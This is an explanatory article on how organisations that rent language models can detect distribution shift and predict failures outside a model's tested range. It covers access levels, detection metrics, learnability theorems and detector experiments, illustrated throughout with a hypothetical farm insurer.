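# Can deployers detect that their use case lies outside a model's tested distribution?

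## What a deployer can see, and what counts as outside the tested range

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue, answer or act on the text it receives. Few organisations train their own. Most rent or download a general model from a company that did, and use it for their own tasks, such as answering customers or summarising medical notes. The company chose the questions and conditions under which it tested the model before release, and its customers seldom know exactly what they were. Problems can follow from *distribution shift*, the long-established machine learning term for any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Researchers have mostly studied distribution shift from the position of someone who holds the training data, which an organisation that rents a model does not have.

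The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model. The *deployer* is an organisation that uses someone else's model for its own purposes. The European Union's AI Act divides the roles more finely. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and a "downstream provider" is one that builds a system around a model, whoever made the model. A company that builds a rented model into its own software and then uses the result would often be both, but "deployer" is precise enough here.

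A hypothetical insurer covers small farms and receives claims as short messages in English and Swahili. It sends each message to a general language model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one company's software call another's), and the model assigns the claim to one of three queues: pay now, ask for photographs, or send an assessor. The insurer has a few hundred old claims, nearly all in English, for which its staff know the right queue.

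### The training distribution and the tested distribution

The *training distribution* is the range of data from which the model learned. The *tested distribution* is the range of inputs, users and conditions on which somebody evaluated it. In a textbook experiment the two are nearly the same, because the researcher collects one set of labelled photographs, trains on most of it and tests on the rest. With a general language model they differ more. The training data may include thousands of pages of Swahili farming advice, even if no test included a question about a Swahili insurance claim. Anyone can download many of the standard tests, but developers of commercial models mostly keep their training data private. An insurer using such a model can therefore compare its claims with part of the test data but almost none of the training data.

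A tested distribution also includes how questions are presented and scored. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. A score on English multiple-choice questions therefore applies to that format and scoring method. According to *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a pipeline for auditing AI systems with simulated users, the rate an audit measures applies to the conversations its design generates. Running more conversations narrows the error bars around that rate, but extending it to real traffic or a broader mix of users requires a separate argument connecting the audit to those settings.

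It would be convenient to fall back on the training distribution and ask only whether an input resembles what the model learned from. Older research did this, and for a classifier that knows ten kinds of object, an eleventh kind is plainly outside. Training on much of the web spoils the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the training mix as

$$P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j,$$

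where each $P_j$ is one source, say English news or Swahili forums, and $\alpha_j$ is its share. A source with a share of one in a million is formally inside the mix, and the model may still have learned very little from it. Being "in distribution" becomes a matter of degree, and the deployer does not know the shares. For models that handle both images and text, *OODBench* (2026) calls the older, category-based definition of unfamiliar data ill-posed in theory and unverifiable in practice. The experimenters behind *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) met the same obstacle and built a toy: they trained a model from scratch on short machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then added typos, so that they could be fairly sure the typos were new to it.

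Other researchers define familiar inputs by a sample that the user holds, instead of a training range that outsiders can't inspect. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) treats inputs as familiar if they resemble the specialised dataset on which someone fine-tuned (further trained) the model. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026), the familiar inputs are the requests that a given AI agent is supposed to handle. Such a sample is called a *reference set*, and *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the reference set. If the insurer uses last year's English claims as its reference set, the detector can show that a message is unlike those claims, but this doesn't show that the message is unlike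 anything the developer tested.

### Three questions

A deployer who worries about being outside the tested range may be asking any of these:

- Are my inputs unlike the tested ones?
- Will the model do worse on them?
- Has anyone evaluated a use like mine?

These questions call for different evidence, and the answer to one can mislead about another. A claim typed entirely in capitals looks unlike everything in the insurer's reference set, yet a capable model will probably sort it correctly. But the model can send a familiar-looking claim in ordinary English to the wrong queue because the correct choice depends on a policy clause it has never seen.

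*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an image classifier's uncertainty, which many detectors treat as a sign of unfamiliarity, can be misleading. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane shares the feature it uses to tell the two animals apart. It may also have low confidence on a blurred image of an ordinary cat. Measuring how far an input's internal representation lies from those of familiar inputs can also fail. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the distance measure separated dogs from familiar images hardly better than guessing. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues,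 2024) uses a separate term, misclassification detection, for spotting wrong answers on familiar inputs.

A deployer can't tell from the inputs alone whether anyone has evaluated a similar use. The insurer has to check documents to find out whether someone tested the model on Swahili, on sorting tasks, on claims, and on the combination. The AI Act's "intended purpose" is a poor substitute for these records, since the Act defines it by what the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A general model's stated purpose can easily include farm insurance even if nobody has tested the model on anything similar.

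### Kinds of shift

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ is the right answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes three ways new data can differ from old data.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the right answer to each input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose the insurer opens in a district where most farmers write in Swahili, and the Swahili share of its claims rises from 5% to 60%. The correct queue for each message is the same as before.

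In *label shift*, the frequency of the right answers, $P(y)$, changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose a drought raises the share of claims that need an assessor from a tenth to half, but these claims read the same as before. If the model is right on 70% of the claims that need an assessor and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy falls from 92.5% to 82.5%, even though no individual message looks unusual.

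In *concept shift*, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if the insurer decides that small livestock losses no longer need a visit, the right response to a message about two dead goats changes from "send an assessor" to "pay now". The message itself is the same, so a deployer cannot detect the shift from inputs alone. It can also be impossible to distinguish label shift from covariate shift using data alone, under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). Terms also vary between papers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and answer, whereas Li and colleagues use it for categories that are new to the model.

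These definitions assume single inputs and single answers, but deployed language models also face changes that no single message shows. The users may change. A broker who files for fifty farms may send messages much like a farmer's but tend to leave out different details. Conversations may get longer, so that a model that scored well on one-off questions now has to keep track of thirty exchanges. The insurer may let the model look up weather records or policy files, which can then introduce errors. The insurer may also remove the clerk who used to check each decision. The inputs and right answers then stay the same, but the stakes are higher and a previously tolerable error rate no longer is. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* counts interaction protocols and goals as part of the distribution. It adds that in interactive use the data depend on the model's own behaviour. In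 an example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, a lender's model associates Oxford shoes with loan repayment, the lender acts on it, and soon every applicant wears Oxfords. Farmers can similarly learn which words get claims paid quickly.

The model can also change after testing, so a test result from March may describe a slightly different system from the one in use in June. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes on 29 endpoints. They had no ground truth to check against, and the providers they contacted either did not reply or would not give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models hosted by other companies, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none.

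### Levels of access

What a deployer can find out depends heavily on what it can see. Most have *black-box access*: they send inputs and read outputs, without weights, internal states or token probabilities. (A token is a word or piece of a word, and its probability is the model's own estimate that it comes next.)

| What the deployer has | What this permits |
|---|---|
| Text only | Comparing inputs with a reference set by means of a separate model; asking the model how sure it is; repeating a question and counting disagreements; paying staff to check a sample of answers |
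| Token probabilities | Reading how likely the model found the words it wrote; noticing silent changes to the model at little cost |
| Open weights | Reading internal states; computing how probable the model finds an input text; fine-tuning; keeping one version fixed |
| The developer's test data | Using the tested inputs themselves as the reference set; splitting a published score by language or task; rerunning the test with the deployer's own instructions and tools |

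The first three rows build on one another. Access to test data is separate, because a company can publish a model's weights and keep its tests private, or the reverse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation for outside evaluators, treating access to the model and information about it (training data, internal results) as two aspects. It counts token probabilities as "grey-box" access, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for having the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system without the model's weights or training data, typically as a company that deploys someone else's model. The insurer therefore has black-box access under the first definition and grey-box access under the second.

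Those logs are useful because they show the insurer every claim that arrives, which the developer may not see, and the insurer can pay people to label some of them. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts detection methods by whether the user has examples of unfamiliar data and whether the familiar examples are labeled.

Token probabilities are getting harder to obtain from the largest developers. Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers not to request them unless the model's reasoning is turned off, which is not possible with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page on using its models through software written for OpenAI's, lists the field for them as always empty. Google has returned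 the 20 most likely tokens at each step, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, but one customer's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities. A deployer may therefore be able to use a method that needs token probabilities with a smaller or older model but not with the strongest ones.

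Access to training data is even rarer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that the outside specialists whom developers invite to evaluate the leading models rarely, if ever, get it, so an insurer that pays per message is unlikely to get it either.

### How to read the measures

An *uncertainty signal* is anything in a model's behaviour that can be used to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Three numbers come up repeatedly in research on detectors and uncertainty signals.

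*AUROC* is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three unfamiliar claims strangeness scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four familiar claims 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The unfamiliar claim scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar claim, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 for spotting unfamiliar inputs may have a far lower AUROC for spotting wrong answers.

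*FPR@95* is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. If 20 of 50 unfamiliar claims get through, FPR@95 is 40%. A good AUROC can accompany a poor FPR@95. In one of Shaheen and Mendelson's analyses, the averages were 0.916 and 39%, respectively. Neither metric reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If the insurer receives 1,000 claims a week, 20 of them unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR@95 of 40% flags 12 of the 20 and also 49 of the 980 ordinary claims, so about four in five flags are false alarms.

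*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, and *expected calibration error (ECE)* is the average gap between the two. Suppose a model attaches 90% confidence to ten answers and gets seven right, a gap of 20 points, then attaches 60% to another ten and gets six right, a gap of zero. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the plain average of the two gaps, 10 points or 0.10. A low ECE does not make confidence useful for picking out errors. If a model attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but the insurer cannot use its confidence to choose which claims to check by hand.

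## What can be proved about detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting failure

An insurer with a batch of old claims and a batch of new ones can use well-understood statistical tools to find out whether the two differ. Predicting whether the difference will make the model fail is much harder, and can be impossible without further assumptions.

### Showing that two samples differ

A *two-sample test* is a procedure for deciding whether two sets of examples came from the same distribution. Many classical tests compare one number at a time, such as message length, so they suit text poorly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed a version in which a classifier makes the comparison. The insurer could take 500 old claims and 500 new ones, mark each with its batch, and shuffle them. It sets aside 200, half from each batch, trains a small classifier on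 the other 800 to guess the batch, and counts the right guesses among the 200. If both batches came from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance, and its accuracy will be near 50%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/(4n)}$ for $n$ held-out items. An accuracy of 60% on 200 items gives

$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{\sqrt{1/(4 \times 200)}} \approx 2.8,$$

or 2.8 standard deviations above chance. Luck alone would produce a result that high about once in 400 tries.

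The outcome depends on the number of claims. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation, if the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, a test at the usual 5% significance level detects the difference 89% of the time with 200 held-out claims but only 41% of the time with 50. A small deployer's failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists. With 20,000 held-out claims, an accuracy of 52% gives a $z$ of 5.7, which is highly significant even though the batches are nearly indistinguishable. Accuracy is therefore a better measure of a shift's size than $z$, and reading the claims that the classifier placed most confidently can show what changed.

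Other tests don't need a trained classifier. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) turns texts into points in space, pools the reference sample with the new one, and counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour is another reference point. With 100 old claims, 100 new ones and no shift, the expected count is about 50, and a count well above that indicates a difference. The points come from a language model's internal states, so a deployer with black-box access would need a separate embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.

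Real traffic shifts so much that a positive result is unsurprising. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared samples of 1,000 English prompts that people had sent to OpenAI models. On a similarity scale where values near 0 mean a large shift, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places averaged 0.05. They also fine-tuned three fairly small open models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons against copies fine-tuned on data from the new group. A model can lose most comparisons with answers that are slightly worse but still right, so this figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy.

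A two-sample test also gives no information about the right answers. It would flag a batch of claims written in capitals even if the model still sorted them correctly, and it would miss a change in the claims rules.

### Why new inputs alone do not determine accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, considered a deployer who knows far more than the insurer. This deployer knows the exact old distribution of inputs and right answers, $p_s(x,y)$, and the exact new distribution of inputs, $p_t(x)$, and lacks only the right answers to the new inputs. Their Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions, the deployer can work out a model's accuracy on the new inputs if and only if this knowledge uniquely determines $p_t(y \mid x)$, the distribution of right answers for each new input.

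If only one set of right answers is possible, the deployer can find the model's error rate by comparing its answers with that set. To prove the converse, suppose that two accounts of the right answers, A and B, both fit everything the deployer knows but disagree about some messages. Now take a model that, on every such message, gives an answer that is more likely to be right under B than under A. It makes more errors if A is true than if B is true. The deployer can't tell which is true, so it can't determine the error rate. The proposition covers arbitrary models. For one particular model, the disagreements might cancel out, leaving the same error rate under A and B, but the deployer would need some reason to think so.

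It follows, as their Corollary 1, that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, one for each right answer, whose proportions change. The same data are then compatible with covariate shift and with label shift, and the two call for different calculations:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right], \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{label}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right].$$

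Each formula is a weighted average of the model $f$'s errors on the old data. The first gives more weight to inputs that have become more common, and the second to examples whose right answers have become more common.

The same conflict appears with simpler numbers. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 1,000 old claims needed an assessor. Of those, 180 mentioned a dead animal, and so did 80 of the other 800. The model sends a claim to an assessor exactly when it mentions a dead animal, so it made 100 errors, a rate of 10%. This season 58% of claims mention a dead animal, up from 26%. Label shift and covariate shift could each explain the same messages, but they give different error rates. Under label shift, a drought has raised the share of claims that need an assessor from 20% to 60%, and the error rate is still 10%. Under covariate shift, more farmers mention dead animals because a new form asks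 about them, but claims with and without a mention each need an assessor as often as before, and the error rate rises to 19%.

Garg and colleagues state that in their example the two errors differ for every model. This is slightly too strong, because the errors are equal if the two answers were equally common in the old data and the model's cut-off lies midway between the curves. The corollary needs only one case in which the errors differ.

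With the right assumption, the calculation is simple. Suppose the model is right on 95% of English claims and 60% of Swahili ones, and the mix moves from 80% English and 20% Swahili to 30% and 70%. If accuracy within each language stays the same, overall accuracy falls from

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.3 \times 95\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 70.5\%.$$

The insurer needs no new labels for this, but the result depends heavily on its old ones. If the two accuracies come from 100 labelled claims, only 20 of those were in Swahili, and 12 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Because of that uncertainty alone, the new overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 85%.

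If the claims rules change as well, the estimate can be wrong by almost any amount. For example, accuracy drops by up to 30 points if the new rule on small livestock covers 30% of claims and the model still sends them all to an assessor. A wider change could push accuracy close to zero, or raise it if the new rules happen to fit the model's decisions better. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, which estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, has the same limit.

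### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A deployer might settle for a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs one at a time. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest its family of rules allows as the number of familiar examples grows. The algorithm must do this at a guaranteed rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

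If any pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is allowed, the task is not learnable for any non-trivial family of rules, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose the familiar claims come from farmers and the unfamiliar ones from brokers, and some claims could have come from either. The best rule accepts these ambiguous claims if brokers are rare and flags them if brokers are common. A sample of farmers' claims contains no information about how common brokers will be, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases.

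Fang and colleagues proved another impossibility theorem that holds even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. It covers families of rules with a finite VC dimension, where the VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. The theorem applies if, for any given input, some rule in the family flags it, and at least one rule accepts infinitely many inputs. A finite VC dimension is usually enough for ordinary classification, and neural networks of a fixed size generally have one. Similar theorems hold when detectors are scored by AUROC instead of error rate.

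The theorems have exits, and Fang and colleagues looked for them systematically:

- With a finite number of possible inputs, no overlap and a large enough network, the task is learnable. Text meets the first condition on paper. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ messages of 100 tokens, which is a finite number, but nobody could collect a sample that covers them.
- With a finite list of possible familiar distributions and bounded inputs, the task is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds: for each familiar distribution, a single rule must come close to the best possible result on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.
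- With a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, known as far-OOD detection, the task is learnable under suitable conditions on the inputs and the rules.

They describe the theory of near-OOD detection, where unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones, as an open question. For the insurer, a broker's claim would be near-OOD, while a stray pizza order would be far-OOD.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) replied that much of the pessimism comes from how Fang and colleagues define learnability. That definition is *uniform*, meaning that one sample size has to be enough for every case under consideration. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the number of familiar examples needed can depend on the case, and the algorithm may keep drawing them until it has enough. It still stops eventually and meets its error target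 with high probability, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, nothing more | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of known size between them | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, within known limits | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
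| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

When the gap is known, the algorithm accepts any input within that distance of a familiar example. The smoothness result matters more because it covers some near-OOD cases that the earlier theory left open.

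Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthened one of the negative results. If the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, every algorithm has some case in which its expected error is at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs. When one input in ten is unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, using a case in which familiar inputs can be any number from 0 to 1 except one. However many familiar numbers an algorithm has seen, it cannot tell which number is missing.

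The reply helps explain why practical detectors work, but it gives a deployer little to act on. The algorithms take the size of the gap or the degree of smoothness as input, and the insurer knows neither. The gap and the smoothness also depend on how the insurer turns messages into points. An embedding model may put Swahili messages far from English ones, but put a claim under a new policy clause right beside an old claim.

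Deployers also have a log of real traffic, which these theorems leave out. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, assume an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, such as this log, alongside labelled familiar ones. Their method trains a classifier on the familiar data and computes how training on each logged input would change its weights. Inputs become candidate outliers if their weight changes are unusually large along the direction in which those changes vary most. A detector then learns to separate these candidates from the familiar data. Du and colleagues proved bounds on the errors of both steps, provided there is enough data and unfamiliar inputs would change the weights differently from familiar ones. The insurer could do this with a small classifier of its own, without access to the rented model's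 weights. The guarantee covers unfamiliar inputs like those already in the log, so it may not cover a new kind of claim that appears next year.

### Refusing a whole batch

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't measure a model's accuracy. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) proposed a way to guarantee accuracy without assuming anything about the new inputs, by allowing the algorithm to reject them. The algorithm receives labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones, and either rejects the new batch or accepts it and returns a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's error on the new inputs must, with high probability, be below a chosen limit. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm must, with high probability, accept. This second requirement prevents the algorithm from meeting the first by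 rejecting every batch.

One of their algorithms compares *moments*, which are averages of products of input features. If any moment up to a chosen degree $k$ differs noticeably between the new inputs and the old distribution, the algorithm rejects the new inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the old labelled data and uses its sign as the answer. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so when the moments match, polynomials that nearly agree on the old inputs also nearly agree on the new ones. If two polynomials tightly enclose the true rule from above and below, the fitted polynomial also stays close to it on the new inputs.

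The proofs cover simple rules, such as decision trees and halfspaces (which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold), and they assume well-behaved training data, such as a bell-shaped distribution. The computation required rises steeply with the number of features. With 100 features, there are already about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to some small neural networks, including networks with one hidden layer, but these are still far simpler than a language model. The guarantees also apply to a classifier that the algorithm trains itself, so they don't cover a rented model.

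Refusing single inputs would suit the insurer better, since it could pass the unusual claims to a clerk. An older framework, *PQ learning*, takes this approach. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), its original algorithm looks for classifiers that agree on the old data but disagree on the new, and abstains where they disagree. The definition of PQ learning limits how many old inputs an algorithm may refuse, but not how many new ones. If Swahili was rare enough in the old claims, an algorithm could refuse every Swahili claim and still meet the definition. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if nothing is assumed about the training data either, refusing batches and refusing single inputs are equally hard computationally. Known hardness results for PQ learning therefore apply to refusing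 batches too, and efficient algorithms for refusing batches need assumptions about the training data even for halfspaces.

None of this removes the problem of changed answers. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out a standard bound:

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{error on old data} + \text{disc} + \lambda.$$

The discrepancy, disc, measures how much more often the model disagrees with some rule in a chosen family on the new inputs than on the old. A deployer can estimate it without new labels, although the computation can be intractable. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single rule in the family achieves, and in general nobody can estimate it without labels for the new data. If the mix of claims stays the same but the insurer changes the right answer for 30% of them,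 every fixed rule is wrong about each of those claims either before or after the change, so $\lambda$ is at least 30%. A testable learner must accept this batch, because the inputs have not changed. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that no such learner can avoid an error that grows with $\lambda$.

### Which assumptions a deployer could check

The insurer can partly check whether its labelled claims cover the kinds it now receives by counting claims in each language, region, length range and type of loss. The reweighted estimate is unreliable for any kind with few labelled examples. Counting finds only the differences that somebody thought to look for, though a two-sample test may find others.

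A deployer can often find out more easily than the developer whether the right answers have changed. The insurer, for example, writes its own claims rules. Its staff could re-sort 50 randomly chosen old claims under the current rules. If every answer matches the old one, the share of old claims whose answer has changed is probably below about 6%. This check misses changes that affect only new kinds of claim.

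A few new labels can also distinguish covariate shift from label shift. In the dead-animal example, covariate shift implies that 69% of claims that mention a dead animal need an assessor, and label shift implies 93%. Among 30 such claims, about 21 would need an assessor under covariate shift and about 28 under label shift, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. If the share is between 69% and 93%, neither formula applies.

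A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is much harder to verify, because the insurer would need examples of unfamiliar claims it has not yet received. It can use past logs to rule out a gap, but not to establish that one will persist.

Several of these checks need staff to label claims. If those claims are a random sample of new ones, the labels also measure the model's accuracy directly. If the model is right on 70 of 100, its estimated accuracy is 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. This estimate applies to the period in which those claims arrived, so the insurer would have to sample again after a change in its rules, its customers or the model.

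## Experiments with detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Proofs rule out a detector that works on every kind of data, but a detector may still work well on a particular deployer's data. To test a detector, researchers usually treat one dataset as familiar, mix in examples from another, and measure how well the detector separates the two. A high score means the detector can tell the datasets apart, but it doesn't show that the model gets the unfamiliar examples wrong.

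### Four ways to score an input

Most detectors reduce an input to one number and flag the input if that number passes a threshold, which the user sets with familiar examples.

*Maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any answer:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(y = c \mid x).$$

Suppose the insurer trains its own small classifier. If the classifier gives a claim probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for the three queues, the score is the highest of these, 0.90. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give a score of 0.40, which suggests that the claim is unfamiliar. Entropy, maximum logit and energy scores work similarly. Researchers call all four scores *logit-based* after logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities.

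*Mahalanobis distance* uses a network's internal features instead. The network turns each input into a list of numbers $z$, and the detector computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists over familiar examples. The distance of a new input is

$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

The covariance matters because familiar inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another, a displacement of 5 units adds 0.25 to $d^2$ in the first direction and 25 in the second.

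*Likelihood* is the probability that a language model gives to the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Low likelihood is supposed to indicate unfamiliar text, but it also falls with length, because a text's likelihood is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A five-token pizza order with a probability of 0.05 per token gets a likelihood of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. A 50-token insurance claim with a probability of 0.3 per token gets about $7 \times 10^{-27}$, so the pizza order looks far more familiar. *Perplexity* corrects for length by averaging over tokens.

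The *likelihood ratio* compares two models, one fine-tuned on familiar text and the base model it came from:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}.$$

Fine-tuning on claims makes claims more probable, so a claim gets a low ratio and a pizza order gets a higher one. In theory, if a deployer knew the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar text, their ratio would be the best possible test. The base model stands in for the distribution of unfamiliar text, which the deployer doesn't know.

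### Early results with language models

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested several of these scores on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* In their far-OOD tests, the familiar texts were newsgroup posts or film-review sentences, and the unfamiliar ones came from other datasets. Their near-OOD tests used short requests to a virtual assistant about banking or travel, with half the kinds of request in each domain counted as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar.

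Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the far-OOD tests at every model size. On the near-OOD tests, its AUROC was about 0.90 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.95 to 0.96 with the largest. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, did about as well. At the FPR@95 threshold, 57% to 74% of near-OOD requests still passed the detector with the smallest model, and 8% to 26% passed with the largest.

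MSP did much worse before fine-tuning, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.62 when newsgroup posts were the familiar data. A model that has not learned the list of categories often has difficulty producing their names, so its probabilities for those names are not very informative. After fine-tuning on the newsgroup categories, the smallest model reached an AUROC of 0.96.

Zhang and colleagues compared plain likelihood with the likelihood ratio, using Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The AUROCs below are for the smaller Llama 2 model, fine-tuned only on the familiar text in each row.

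| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | Two other kinds of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | Requests outside 150 known kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
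| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

In the first row, likelihood ranks almost every pair in the wrong order because the review sentences are much shorter than the posts. The last row shows a weakness of the ratio. Spammers misspell words to evade filters, so the base model, which learned mostly from ordinary language, represents spam poorly. On CLINC150, an older method that uses Mahalanobis distance and the category labels reached 0.982, well above the ratio's score.

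Short questions were harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate competition problems from general yes-or-no questions using MetaMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13, far worse than guessing. The ratio for the model's answer, given the question, reached 0.75. Unfamiliar questions tend to produce strange answers. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered 30. With a model fine-tuned on legal text, the score that had worked best for mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.13 on the same yes-or-no questions. The ratio for the answer by itself reached 0.89. A deployer wouldn't know which version of the ratio to use without examples of unfamiliar questions.

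All these models are small and old by late-2026 standards, but the results are still useful because most newer detectors use the same scores or variations on them.

### Why features and uncertainty can mislead

Li and colleagues argue that neither feature-based nor logit-based detectors show that an input came from another distribution, because the first measure only whether the input produces unusual features and the second only whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Their experiments mostly use image classifiers, where researchers can control what the model has learned.

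A classifier for images of airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes. But Mahalanobis distance separated images of dogs from images of the three classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the classifier's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely.

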